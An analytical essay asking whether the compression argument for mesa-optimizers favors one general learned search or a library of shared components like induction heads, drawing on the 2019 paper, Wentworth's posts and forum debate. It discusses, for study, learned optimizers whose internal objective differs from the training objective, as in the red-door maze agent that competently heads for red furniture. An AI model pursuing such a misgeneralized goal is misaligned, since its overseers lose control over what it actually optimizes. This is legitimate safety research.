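# Shared Components or One General Search: What the Compression Argument for Mesa-Optimizers Requires

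## The compression argument for mesa-optimizers and the kinds of sharing it might mean

A mesa-optimizer is a learned model, such as a neural network, that itself runs an optimization process. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a theoretical paper on AI safety, and asked when training would produce such a model. Part of their answer concerns compression. Training tends to favor simple programs, and a short program that searches for good answers can produce complicated behavior in many situations, so training may favor programs that search. This matters for safety because a model that searches needs some criterion for what counts as a good answer, and no programmer writes that criterion down.

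A network can also save space by reusing components. Researchers studying the internals of small language models have found components that each perform one simple operation, such as continuing a pattern from earlier in the text, wherever that operation helps. In principle, a compact network could handle many tasks by combining such components into narrow routines, without any search. Whether this undercuts the compression argument depends on exactly what Hubinger and colleagues assumed.

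### Base optimizers, mesa-optimizers and mesa-objectives

Engineers train a neural network by choosing a score and running a process, usually gradient descent, that adjusts the network's parameters in small steps that improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and the score the base objective. They define an optimizer as a system that searches a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or the like for ones that do well on an objective the system itself represents. To search in this sense, the system must contain both candidates to compare and a criterion for comparing them.

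The definition concerns only a system's internal structure. Designers optimize bottle caps to keep water in bottles, but a bottle cap doesn't compare alternatives. Training tunes a typical image classifier heavily, but the classifier presumably just maps pixels to labels. Much of what a trained network does may consist of heuristics, which are simple learned rules that produce an answer or a hint for a given situation without weighing alternatives.

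When the base optimizer produces a model that does search, that model is a mesa-optimizer (*mesa*, "below", is used as an opposite of *meta*, "above"), and the criterion by which its search ranks candidates is its mesa-objective. The example in the 2019 paper is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. In training, every door happens to be red. Suppose the agent learns to plan by considering several routes, predicting where each one leads, and taking the one that ends at something red. Its mesa-objective is then "reach something red", while the base objective is "reach a door", and both favor the same behavior in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent will navigate competently to the furniture. An agent could also have passed training with a habit like "turn toward red patches", without comparing routes. That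 agent would have no mesa-objective, although an observer might still describe it as trying to reach something red.

The paper clarifies that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network when the network implements an optimization process, not to a subsystem or an agent that has developed inside it.

### Many situations and a limited budget

Hubinger and colleagues give two arguments about how the task affects the chance of getting a mesa-optimizer. They have different premises, and only one is about compression.

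The other argument starts from optimization power, which the paper measures in bits. Halving the set of candidates counts as one bit, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesized that any given level of performance requires some minimum number of bits. The base optimizer can supply them during training, by tuning the model's responses in advance, or the model can supply them when it runs, by searching for a good action in its current situation. Many models of the time used far more computation in training than in any single run, and for these they thought it was better to do nearly all the optimization in training. This would produce "a network of highly-tuned heuristics". They doubted that this approach would scale to chess, Go and shogi, where the best programs ran an explicit tree search during play.

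Their toy model puts the trade-off into one line:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Here *N* is the number of different instances in the environment. *P* is the total optimization power, in bits, that the base optimizer applies, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The learned model applies *x* bits of optimization power in each instance, and *f(x)* is the number of bits the base optimizer must use to obtain a model capable of that. The base optimizer uses the remaining *P − f(x)* bits to tune responses directly. These bits are divided among all the instances, so each gets 1/*N* of them, whereas the model can apply all *x* bits of its own search to every instance it encounters. *x\** is the value of *x* that maximizes the total optimization power per instance, subject to *f(x)* not exceeding *P*.

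Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of run-time search takes ten bits of training effort, so that *f(x)* = 10*x*. With two instances and no search, each instance receives 500 bits of tuning. Each bit of search gives every instance one bit but takes away five bits of its tuning, so the best *x* is zero. With 1,000 instances and no search, each instance receives only one bit of tuning. A bit of search now takes away only a hundredth of a bit of tuning per instance, so it is best to put all the training effort into search, which gives every instance 100 bits. The switch comes at *N* = 10. In general, an extra bit of search is worthwhile when the training effort it takes, *f′(x)*, is smaller than *N*. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also posted this part of the paper on a forum as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, where a commenter noted that as *N* goes to infinity, the tuning term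 vanishes and only *x* remains.

The result depends on two assumptions. One, stated in the main text, is that each instance "requires a completely distinct policy to succeed in". This justifies dividing by *N*, because if nothing learned for one instance helps with any other, tuning has to start from scratch each time. According to a footnote, *N* is somewhat vague because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. For example, an environment may have two broad categories of situation with endless small variations inside each. The suggested remedy is to hold every level fixed except one and vary the diversity there. This makes *N* better defined, but it doesn't show that real instances have no policy in common.

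The other assumption, stated in a footnote, is that the cost *f(x)* does not depend on *N*, because optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment. A commenter on the forum version called this plainly false, arguing that useful search has to incorporate knowledge of the domain or it will redo work that training has already done. The commenter added that problems that are intractable in general often become easy when a search exploits their particular structure. For example, finding the longest path through a network of points is hard in general but easy if the connections are one-way and never loop back. The reply conceded that the cost varies with the environment, but made the weaker claim that it varies less than the amount of optimization the environment calls for. This is plausible, but it makes the second assumption an empirical claim about search in neural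 networks, and the paper has no measurements to settle it.

The assumption about distinct policies is the more open to objection of the two. Another commenter pointed out that common practice seems to contradict it. Developers pre-train a model on broad data because what it learns there carries over to many later tasks, and GPT-2 (a language model from 2019) did well on a range of tasks with a single policy for predicting text. If a piece of tuning helps in half of all instances, dividing by *N* greatly understates its value, and a model that included such shared components might give a different result. The toy model compares run-time search with tuning that is never reusable, so we can learn little from it about a network that reuses most of what it learns. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as a toy that makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions".

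### Short descriptions of complex policies

Hubinger and colleagues argue that some tasks require a very complex policy, while base optimizers are generally biased toward models of lower complexity. Other things being equal, the base optimizer therefore has an incentive to find a highly compressed policy, meaning one with a short description length, which takes few bits to write down however long it takes to run. They add that a penalty on running time would push against search. A policy can be compressed by exploiting general features of the task instead of memorizing the right output for every input, and they write that a mesa-optimizer "is an example of such a policy".

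"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that search can make a model simpler in two ways. The model need not encode the policy it ends up following, only how to search for one. It also needs less built-in knowledge of which features of the environment matter if it can identify them at runtime. The effect should be strongest where details vary widely but the high-level structure stays the same. For example, chess has an enormous number of positions, but heuristic-guided tree search plays well in all of them. By contrast, a classifier that must learn random labels has no pattern to compress.

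Suppose a model must output a path from start to finish through a maze. It could store the route turn by turn, but the list gets longer as the route does. It could instead use a general path-finding algorithm, which has a fairly small description whose size does not grow with the maze. With 10,000 two-way junctions along the route, the stored list needs about 10,000 bits, while a simple path-finder might plausibly fit in fewer. With twenty junctions, the list is much shorter. The paper concludes that a base optimizer that selects for short programs "might find a mesa-optimizer that can solve all mazes", even though training contained a single maze. The toy model's argument depended entirely on high diversity, but here a strong enough pressure toward short descriptions can replace it.

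The passage gives a reason to expect some compressed policy that uses general features of the task, and it puts mesa-optimizers in that class. It does not show that they are the shortest members of the class, or the ones that training reaches first. The maze example compares search only with a memorized route. Evan Hubinger, the lead author, drew the same contrast in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, where he described search as a form of compression. He said that a lookup table that reproduces an optimizer's behavior is fast but huge, while the optimizer is slower and much smaller. That seems right, but a lookup table is about the least compressed policy there is, so the comparison shows little about whether search is shorter than other compressed policies.

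Mazes themselves supply a rival of the kind the passage leaves out. If the entrance and exit are both on the outer edge, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall will always get out. The rule fits in a sentence, and the walker never lists routes or scores them. A computer scientist may object that in a simple maze the wall-follower traces out a depth-first search, a standard way of exploring branching paths. The objection is fair, because the boundary of search is unclear. The forum post *Searching for Search*, which starts from the 2019 definition, even says that "we don't even know what 'search' is". By the letter of that definition, though, the hand-on-the-wall rule is not an optimizer, since it represents no objective, so one algorithm can cover every case without being a search.

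In the AXRP interview, Hubinger guessed that search would not be especially hard to express in a network's weights. He said he had no strong results to support this guess, because nobody understood the biases of neural network training well enough. At the time, he also guessed that most trained systems did not have this internal structure.

### What an induction head does

The clearest known example of compact reuse comes from language models. Most of these are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token. Each layer adds to the numbers in these lists, and the layers contain components called attention heads. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that the basic action of an attention head is to move information, by reading from one token's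 list and writing to another's. One set of weights controls which tokens the head reads from, and another controls what it copies from them.

An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns it has met earlier in the same text. Take the sequence "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", and let the model predict the next token. Two heads in different layers cooperate:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies into each token's list the identity of the token just before it. The list for "sat" now records that "cat" preceded it.
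2. At the final "cat", the induction head compares the current token with those records. The match is at "sat", so that is where the head puts its attention.
3. The head copies "sat" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

Once "sat" is in place, the same steps yield "on", then "the", and so on through the sentence. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in transformers with two attention layers and no other processing layers, but not in models with only one attention layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the early "sat" and the late "cat" share no information at first, so one layer has to create the link and another has to use it. Ordinary attention heads turn into these heads during standard training, without anyone designing them.

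*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a random sequence of tokens that then repeats. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head that has merely learned which words tend to go together would fail this test, so an induction head is a small algorithm that works on any tokens. Olsson and colleagues also propose that looser versions of the mechanism, which match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most of a large model's ability to learn from its prompt. They describe their evidence for this as causal in small attention-only models and mostly correlational in large ones.

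They also write that induction heads "search the context", which uses "search" more broadly than the 2019 paper does. The usage is natural, since an attention head assigns a weight to every earlier position. But the candidates are positions in existing text, the test is a fixed one for matching tokens, and the head has no representation of an outcome that the model should reach. An induction head is therefore neither a mesa-optimizer nor evidence of one.

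An induction head does fit the other half of the compression passage fairly well. It uses a general feature of text, that sequences recur, so the network doesn't have to memorize what follows what. The network stores the head once and can use it on a repeated surname, a line of code or a phone number. If a compressed policy is one that uses general features of the task structure, a network full of such parts is at least partly compressed.

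### Three ways to share

Three different arrangements of a trained network all involve sharing. A single model might have to continue a story, find a path through a maze printed as text, and choose a move in a chess position.

In a library without search, the network holds a set of shared components, and specialists (routines that each serve one narrow family of tasks) combine them in different ways. The story specialist uses an induction head to repeat a character's name. The maze specialist might use the same matching operation to align each row of the printed maze with the next, along with a learned rule for ruling out dead ends, and the chess specialist would rely on patterns that usually indicate a good move. No part of the network generates options and ranks them. On AXRP, Hubinger guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, had plenty of heuristics,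 not much search, and no coherent internal objective, although from outside it plainly looked as if it was trying to win. This is close to a library without search, but he did not say how much those heuristics had in common.

A library with a search subroutine has the same structure, except that one of its shared components is a retargetable search, which accepts many different goals as input. The maze specialist passes it a map and an exit. The chess specialist passes it a position and a goal such as winning the queen. The story specialist may never call it. The 2019 paper comes closest to this arrangement when it discusses predicting people. Humans often optimize, so a model that predicts them has to reason about optimization, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could then reuse that machinery to do its own optimizing. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* objected that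 such a policy "contains an optimizer rather than being an optimizer". The arrangement probably meets the literal definition of a mesa-optimizer, which covers any network that implements an optimization process. Its mesa-objective is much less clear, because the criterion changes with every call. On AXRP, Hubinger was asked about a person who plans to play Go and then plans moves in the game. He answered that someone who reuses the same machinery is one optimizer with different targets at different times. That answer works for a person, who has reasons for playing, but it is harder to apply to a subroutine called by a collection of specialists.

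If one search drives everything, the network chooses each output, including the next word of the story, by comparing candidates on the same criterion every time. It may have as many shared components and heuristics as either library, but here they serve the search by proposing candidates, predicting consequences or estimating how promising a line is. Chess programs that combine tree search with learned heuristics work this way within a single game. They do not count as mesa-optimizers because their programmers wrote the search by hand. A network that learned the whole arrangement in training would be the clearest case of a mesa-optimizer, and its mesa-objective would affect everything it did.

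All three arrangements may have many shared components, so counting components cannot distinguish them. They differ in whether anything in the network compares candidates and whether one criterion governs the result. Any of them could be far shorter than a table of memorized answers, the only alternative in the maze example. The worry about a capable model with its own objective applies most directly to the search that drives everything, only in part to a library with a search subroutine, and hardly at all to a library without search. Which of the three does a preference for short programs favor once the tasks are varied, and is the advantage large enough to matter?

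## The view that compression leads to one general search

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made the most developed case for a general search in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. His example is a man who, over a couple of years, built a prototype of an office, found housing for thirteen people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad by Christmas and moderated online debates. The man did most of these jobs decently despite doing them only once, so he can't have learned a separate set of tricks for each. Wentworth explains this by proposing that people have a general ability to find plans for whatever goal they are given. He argues that training should give neural networks a similar ability, because one general ability takes less space than many narrow ones.

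### Goal in, plan out

Some of the people Wentworth talked to pictured search as "babble and prune", which means generating complete candidate plans and discarding the weak ones. This is usually impractical, because a plan with ten choices and ten options for each has ten billion complete versions. Wentworth agrees with these critics that the method is wasteful, but thinks they are wrong to conclude from this that training will not select for search.

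Someone planning a trip to the grocery store narrows the options in steps rather than listing whole trips. Their calendar is nearly full but there are plenty of stores, so they look for a free slot first and then pick a store near wherever they will be at that time. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favors a slot at the end of the day. Each step rules out a huge number of plans without examining any of them. If the ten choices above could be settled one at a time in this way, the planner would consider a hundred options instead of ten billion plans.

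Wentworth therefore defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range, which need not include every possible problem, and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. An observer would check that the search works by evaluating the plan's consequences, but the search itself need not evaluate them. Wentworth counts gathering information, building models of the world and carrying out plans as separate abilities. Wentworth's definition is broader than the 2019 paper's sense of "search", which requires the system to look through candidates.

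For Wentworth, the most important property of such a search is that it is retargetable. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, accepts any start and any destination on a map. The hand-on-the-wall rule for mazes is not retargetable, because it takes no destination as input and only leads out of the maze.

Retargetability lets a search call itself recursively on parts of its own problem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. These are also route-finding problems, so the program can run the same procedure with a new destination. A planner that could only handle Los Angeles to Seattle would need extra machinery for each leg of the trip.

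### A maze without its walls

An efficient search needs hints about where to look first, even if it breaks problems into subproblems. These hints tend to be specialized. For example, heading toward the destination helps a driver but not someone moderating a debate. If every new task required its own set of learned hints, a general search would be no more compact than a collection of specialized procedures.

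Wentworth answers that there are general methods for producing hints, and that the best understood is relaxation. Relaxation ignores most of a problem's many constraints, solves the easy problem that remains, and uses its solution as a guide to the original.

In a maze, the constraints to ignore are the walls. Without them, the shortest route from any point to the exit is a straight line, whose length is easy to compute. Suppose the entrance is at (0, 0) and the exit at (6, 8), with distances in meters. An east corridor leads six meters to (6, 0), and a west corridor leads six meters to (−6, 0). The straight-line distance to the exit is 8 meters from the eastern point and about 14.4 from the western one. Adding the six meters already traveled gives a minimum total of 14 meters for routes through the east and about 20.4 for routes through the west. A* extends the route with the smallest total,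 so it goes east. If it finds an eastern route to the exit that is 18 meters long, it can stop, because every route through the west is longer. If the eastern total passes 20.4 before A* reaches the exit, it switches to the west.

The straight-line distance ignores the walls, so it can never be longer than the true route, and a search can use it to rule out the whole western half of the maze without exploring it. The grocery planner similarly ignored everything except time, found a slot, and then brought the other constraints back. A network that had learned to relax problems by dropping constraints could produce a distance estimate for mazes and a calendar rule for errands without storing either.

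It is less clear how much space the recipe itself would take. Leon Lang, commenting on Wentworth's post, doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction. To follow it, a system must already divide problems into sensible constraints and know which ones it can drop. In a drawing of a maze, the walls are an obvious choice, but it's harder to identify the constraints to drop when settling a neighbor's complaint about a party. Wentworth calls relaxation an existence proof, and it does show that general generators of hints exist, but not that one general enough for all of a network's tasks would be small.

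### Knowledge that serves many goals

A network may not need to generate its hints, though. Wentworth also argues that heuristics usually depend on the environment and only weakly on the goal. Straight-line distance is a decent guide for road trips between most pairs of cities. For a person with little free time, finding a slot first is a good way to plan a meeting, a workout or a vacation. The same rule would work poorly for someone with plenty of free time, because their environment is different.

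He offers two explanations. The first is that an environment imposes the same constraints on everyone who acts in it, such as the laws of physics, human laws, and limits on time and money, and a few of these tend to be the bottleneck for very different goals. The second is his idea of natural abstraction, according to which distant parts of the world affect one another mostly through a few summary quantities, so influencing those quantities is useful for many purposes. The first explanation is easier to accept because it relies only on the common observation that almost every project runs short of the same few things.

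This pattern partly answers the objection, raised against Hubinger and colleagues' toy model, that a useful search needs knowledge of its domain. If the same knowledge serves every goal within a domain, the network has to learn it only once, and a thousand new goals in a familiar environment require little extra training. A thousand new environments would still require much more, unless the network could generate heuristics for them.

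But knowledge that serves many goals is just as useful without a search. An induction head, for example, helps with text on any subject. Specialists for road trips and for deliveries could both use a learned sense of direction. So the claim about heuristics supports compact reuse in general, which a library of shared components also allows.

Wentworth doesn't count stored solutions as heuristics. A system that has already solved a common subproblem can reuse the answer, but he thinks this mostly speeds up the search without steering it. Lucius Bushnaq disagreed in the comments, arguing that heuristics and stored solutions both replace a hard problem with a closely related easier one. The related problem is easier either because it has fewer constraints or because its answer is already known.

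If a network starts with a general search and stores more and more answers, it will increasingly look up plans for familiar problems instead of searching for them. On those problems, it will behave like a library of specialists. An observer could tell the two apart only on a problem for which the network has no stored answer.

### From fewer pieces to one search

Wentworth connects this to training by arguing that a program that needs fewer parameters leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one of them. Ivan Vendrov, who agreed with much of the post, rejected this step for current networks. Even if Wentworth is right, we still need to know what a preference for compact programs would select.

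According to Wentworth, a system that faces a wide variety of problems needs to be general, and a compact one will get its generality from "a smaller number of more general pieces" instead of many specialized ones. He gives general-purpose heuristics, generators of heuristics and general-purpose search as examples, provided that the network can express them and the environment varies enough. He presents this as essentially the 2019 argument for mesa-optimizers.

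Compression plausibly favors a smaller number of more general pieces, but those pieces need not include a general search. An induction head is a general piece, as is a component that recognizes negation or one that tracks which of two people a pronoun refers to. A library of a few dozen such parts, with no search, has fewer and more general pieces than a network with a separate routine for everything. Wentworth's own list includes general heuristics as an item separate from search. Compactness alone therefore favors both the library and the single search over memorization and over specialized routines that share no components.

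Wentworth also argues from recursion. Calling a search on subproblems is widely useful, and a network can encode this much more compactly if it has one search that accepts any goal. This is a good reason to favor a retargetable search over a "hardcoded optimizer", which has a fixed goal built in. If a network is going to plan routes, legs of routes, and detours within legs, one planner that takes a destination is shorter to encode than three planners with fixed destinations. Both options involve search, so the argument explains why a network with several searches would merge them, but not why a network with no search would acquire one.

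Recursion can strengthen the case for search over a library of components, but only for tasks with a great many different subproblems. Many tasks have parts that are themselves tasks, and a network without a search needs a specialist for each part, or at least a rule for combining its components. This takes few bits when the parts are few and recur all the time. When they vary endlessly, as the legs of possible journeys do, the network needs many more specialists and a search looks better. The size of the advantage depends on how many bits each approach takes. It also doesn't follow that the search would control everything, since recursion is just as useful in a library with a search subroutine.

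*Agency As a Natural Abstraction*, another forum post, reaches the same conclusion by a different route. It considers environments such as mathematics or physics, where simple rules produce very complicated behavior. High-level models describe such an environment efficiently, but the objects in these models often behave so differently from their low-level parts that each model needs its own heuristics. With enough models, it becomes efficient to have a general model of how to build and use models. The post claims that this general model necessarily includes the notions of optimization and goals, so mesa-optimization is the natural response to any "sufficiently difficult" training objective.

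The step to a general procedure is reasonable, and it addresses the gap more directly than recursion does because it explains why a collection of specialists would become unwieldy. The word "necessarily" is harder to defend. A general procedure for building models might be a learning rule, which adjusts a model to fit new observations without planning anything. A network can also represent goals without pursuing them. To predict human behavior, it needs to represent what people want, but it doesn't need to rank its own outputs by how well they satisfy those wants.

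### Problems that training never posed

Thane Ruthenis, in the top-ranked comment under Wentworth's post, added an argument that doesn't depend on compactness. Agents in the real world often face new circumstances for which they could not have memorized even a nearly correct response. If failure is fatal, agents without general abilities die. Ruthenis called this a direct pressure toward generality rather than a bias, and thought it was even stronger for agents that must cope with entirely new environments, as he suspects human ancestors did. Wentworth replied that the point was important and missing from his post.

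Ruthenis adds that developers already do something similar, since they don't repeat training examples. The comparison is loose because fresh examples still resemble earlier ones to some degree. Training can't select directly for success on problems outside the training data, since the network gets no feedback on them. If each new example is another maze of the usual kind, the pressure is mild, and a specialist that has learned how mazes work will do fine. The pressure becomes severe only if developers keep introducing tasks that earlier ones did not prepare the network for.

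How much search helps also depends on what is new. Induction heads work even on random tokens, so a shared component can handle new inputs. Search helps most when the goal is new but the environment is familiar. If a network has learned how a city's streets connect, it can find a route to an address that nobody has asked about, while a library of specialists would need one that happened to cover that address. Search helps less in an unfamiliar environment. As a commenter under *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed out in 2019, search generalizes well only if the system can tell which options it has, what each would lead to and how good the results would be. In an unfamiliar city, the network would need a learning rule to learn the streets before search could help.

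In the same thread, the commenter bet that a large enough model, with enough training, could play chess well using only a very large bundle of learned heuristics. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that combined a neural network with a hand-written tree search, was a natural test because the tree search can be switched off. A coauthor of the 2019 paper replied that AlphaZero was still very good without it, at about the level of an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), but not superhuman. The coauthor suspected that the network was already doing some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. The coauthor generally saw this as a matter of degree, with heuristics alone doing pretty well in a diverse environment, added optimization doing better, and more optimization continuing to help.

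The commenter agreed that search improves any given player but argued that this doesn't settle the question, because heuristics alone could in principle reach any level of performance. A third participant responded with an invented game in which two players take turns adding "A" or "B" to a string. After each move, a scrambling function called SHA-256 replaces the string with a new one that looks random. The first player wins if the string begins with a 1 after ten moves. Heuristics seem useless here because no pattern in the current string reveals a good move, but a player can play perfectly by checking every possible continuation, of which there are at most 1,024. The commenter agreed and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted to having no definition of "realistic".

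I find the author's position more useful for deciding what to expect, though it isn't about compression. If more search keeps improving results, then training favors adding search wherever the network has the capacity for it, whether or not search is a short algorithm. Training also favors keeping the heuristics. The result would be a mixture, which could equally be a library with a search subroutine or a search that drives everything.

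### How wide the definition is

Oliver Sourbut pointed out in the comments that Wentworth's definition includes methods Sourbut would not call search. His example is least squares, the standard way of fitting a line to data, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared errors. A direct formula gives the answer. In general it requires inverting a matrix (a grid of numbers), but with only one unknown it reduces to a division. For a line through the origin fitted to the points (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 5), the products of each point's coordinates add up to 28 and the squares of the first coordinates add up to 14, so the best slope is 28/14 = 2. The calculation takes a problem and returns the best possible answer without considering any other slope.

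Sourbut would call matrix inversion a powerful heuristic and reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals. On his account, a person who solves the problem notices its features, recalls the matrix method, judges that it will work and applies it. The recalled method is a proposal, and judging whether it will work is the evaluation. An experienced person may need only one proposal, but the process still counts as search because the person would have rejected the method and looked for another if there had been too many unknowns.

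He allowed that the words "fairly broad range" might exclude matrix inversion from Wentworth's definition, and they probably do exclude it on its own. But a network with a hundred direct methods and a learned rule for choosing the one that applies would produce good solutions to a broad range of problems. It would meet the definition without doing any search. If such a network counts, the claim that compression leads to general-purpose search is much easier to defend, but it no longer distinguishes between the rival views and loses much of its relevance to safety.

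Wentworth seems to have meant something narrower than he wrote. Alex Turner, posting as TurnTrout, suggested "general-purpose planning" as a better name, since "search" makes people think of particular algorithms such as A*. Wentworth replied that he wanted readers to think of those algorithms, because they don't work by babble and prune and he expects human search to differ from it in similar ways. Turner said he was again confused about what the post was arguing.

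Wentworth's exchange with Lang also suggests that his search compares candidates, though far fewer than babble and prune would. Lang observed that someone has to generate options at some point. A website that lists open stores must go through a database to find them, and chess players do sometimes try out moves one by one. Wentworth agreed that this is fine for small subproblems, but said that most of the work lies in reducing a big problem to small ones. If so, his search fits the 2019 definition, and the argument has to show that a compact network would contain such comparisons, not merely that it would turn goals into plans.

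### What the view predicts inside a network

Read this way, the view makes testable predictions. Wentworth thinks trained systems are relatively likely to contain agent-like structure, such as a reusable search module that takes in an explicit objective. If a network has such a module, the same components should be active when it plans a journey, when it plans one leg of that journey, and when it does unrelated tasks, with a different goal represented at the module's input each time. Replacing that representation should make the network pursue the new goal as competently as it pursued the old one. Wentworth lists this kind of retargeting as a possible way to align AI systems. The module should also use largely the same heuristics for different goals in one environment.

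A library without search would also reuse components across tasks, so reuse by itself is weak evidence of search. But no single place in the network would hold the goal, and changing a representation that matters for one specialist would either leave the others unchanged or break them.

Nathan Helm-Burger, another commenter, suggested designing a set of tasks to distinguish an agent that can generate new heuristics for a purpose from one that reuses a few it happened to discover. He expected the first to cope far better with novel tasks. Wentworth also thinks general capability might rise quickly when a system learns general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many general heuristics that the search can use.

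*Clarifying mesa optimization* agrees that networks optimize but makes nearly the opposite prediction about structure. It predicts that optimization in transformers and convolutional networks (a common design for processing images) will not be modular or clearly separate from the rest of the network. It recommends looking for a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities, which current models probably already have and which will improve gradually as models become more powerful. If that is right, even a network that plans well may have no module to find and no single goal representation to replace.

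## The view that compression leads to specialists with shared subroutines

A network with a few dozen general parts and no search would already be compact, and some researchers expect networks to keep roughly this form as they grow. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 LessWrong post, deliberately states a strong version of this view. It claims that a large collection of simple learned rules is a useful model of what neural networks compute. It also claims, with less confidence, that AI needs only to learn more of these rules and how to combine them to reach human-level generality and beyond. The post calls this the heuristics hypothesis.

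### Simple rules in many layers

The author defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. One heuristic might strengthen the evidence for "dog" when earlier layers have found dog ears and a dog snout in a picture. Another might look up the location of the Eiffel Tower and return "Paris". Each layer computes many heuristics in parallel, and later layers use their outputs. The heuristics that find ears use the outputs of simpler ones for edges and textures, and a later heuristic can use "dog" to predict that the caption mentions a leash.

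"Heuristic" in this sense covers any small step inside the network, not only rules that map a situation to an answer or a hint. An induction head would presumably qualify, since matching and copying tokens are simple functions. The bag of heuristics therefore contains both the shared components and the specialists that use them.

According to the author, a network generalizes when it combines its heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. Suppose a network has to describe pictures with ten possible colors and ten possible shapes. Its training data includes thirty of the hundred combinations, with every color and every shape appearing at least once. A network with a separate rule for each combination would fail on the other seventy. A network with ten color rules and ten shape rules could describe a green star even if none appeared in training, because it would have a rule for green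 and a rule for stars.

This only works if some later rule can join any color to any shape. The author also suggests that a network may have to learn how to connect two heuristics as a separate step. If every pair needed its own connection, the network would have to learn a hundred of them and would lose most of its advantage over memorizing combinations. A library therefore needs general ways of joining its parts as well as general parts. The author cites experiments in which transformers combined learned rules in new ways, which shows that gradient descent can find such ways of joining rules, at least on small synthetic tasks.

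The author doesn't deny that language models search or plan, but finds it useful to think of any search as something heuristics carry out. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with a search that drives all of a model's behavior. The rival to Wentworth's view is the narrower claim that combinations of simple rules produce most of the network's behavior and that the network rarely or never compares candidates.

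### How a library differs from memorization

It is easy to hear "bag of heuristics" as "lookup table", but the two are far apart in size. There are a hundred million ways to add two numbers of up to four digits, and a network that memorized them all would need an entry for each. A network that added column by column would need only the sum of any two digits, with or without a carried 1, which makes two hundred entries. It could use the same small table for every column and every pair of numbers. The table is a shared component, the routine that applies it is a specialist, and together they compress the task enormously without a search. (Researchers have found that real language models use a messier collection of rules for arithmetic.)

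A discussion under the post shows how such a library can look like general reasoning from outside. A commenter brought up work by McCoy and coauthors on how well GPT-4 decodes shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". GPT-4 did best on shifts of 13, by far the most common in its training data, but it also did better on small shifts than on large ones. If the model had only memorized common cases, the size of the shift shouldn't matter. The commenter concluded that language models also have a general procedure that gets less reliable as the number of steps grows.

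The author answered that heuristics explain the same pattern. The network might have a rule that moves a letter one place, which it can apply only a limited number of times in a row. If each move worked 98 percent of the time, the network would get 98 percent of letters right with a shift of one, but only about 78 percent with a shift of twelve. The author added that researchers could look inside the network for rules that turn *a* into *b* or *b* into *c*, and for the parts that chain them. The two explanations differ less than they seem to, since a chain of identical moves can reasonably be called either an algorithm or a composition of heuristics. Neither explanation involves comparing candidates, so success on unfamiliar shifts is not evidence of search.

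### Learning skills in order of use

The heuristics hypothesis describes what a trained network contains but explains little about how training produces it. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a mechanism, developed to explain why a language model's average loss (its error in predicting the next token) falls smoothly as models grow, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. In this theory, knowledge comes in discrete units called quanta, such as a fact or a small algorithm. A network has either learned a given quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

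Suppose the *k*-th most useful skill matters for a fraction *p<sub>k</sub>* of all tokens, and that this fraction falls in proportion to *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup>, where α is a positive number. On those tokens the loss is *b* before the network learns the skill and *a* afterwards. Once the network has learned *n* skills, the only loss still to remove comes from tokens that need a rarer one:

$$L_n - L_\infty = (b-a)\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\propto\; n^{-\alpha}$$

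Here *L<sub>n</sub>* is the average loss after the model has learned *n* skills, and *L<sub>∞</sub>* is the loss after it has learned all of them. Summing the tail of the distribution turns *k*<sup>−(α+1)</sup> into *n*<sup>−α</sup>. If α is 1, doubling the number of skills halves the gap between *L<sub>n</sub>* and *L<sub>∞</sub>*. The loss on each skill drops abruptly, but the average loss looks smooth because it combines thousands of these drops.

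To predict from this how loss depends on model size, Michaud and colleagues assumed that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so that loss falls as a power of size with exponent α. For data, they assumed that a network needs some minimum number of examples of each skill to learn it. Rare skills reach that minimum only in large datasets, so the predicted exponent for data is smaller, α/(α+1).

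They first checked the idea on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, the network had to determine whether a particular three of 100 bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned the subtasks abruptly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell along a smooth power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure, which the researchers had built in.

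The evidence from real language is less clear. In the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083. On their assumptions, halving the remaining loss would take more than 4,000 times as many skills. On some tokens, loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it fell at several sizes. Their theory can explain this if most tokens depend on several skills, but they acknowledged that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

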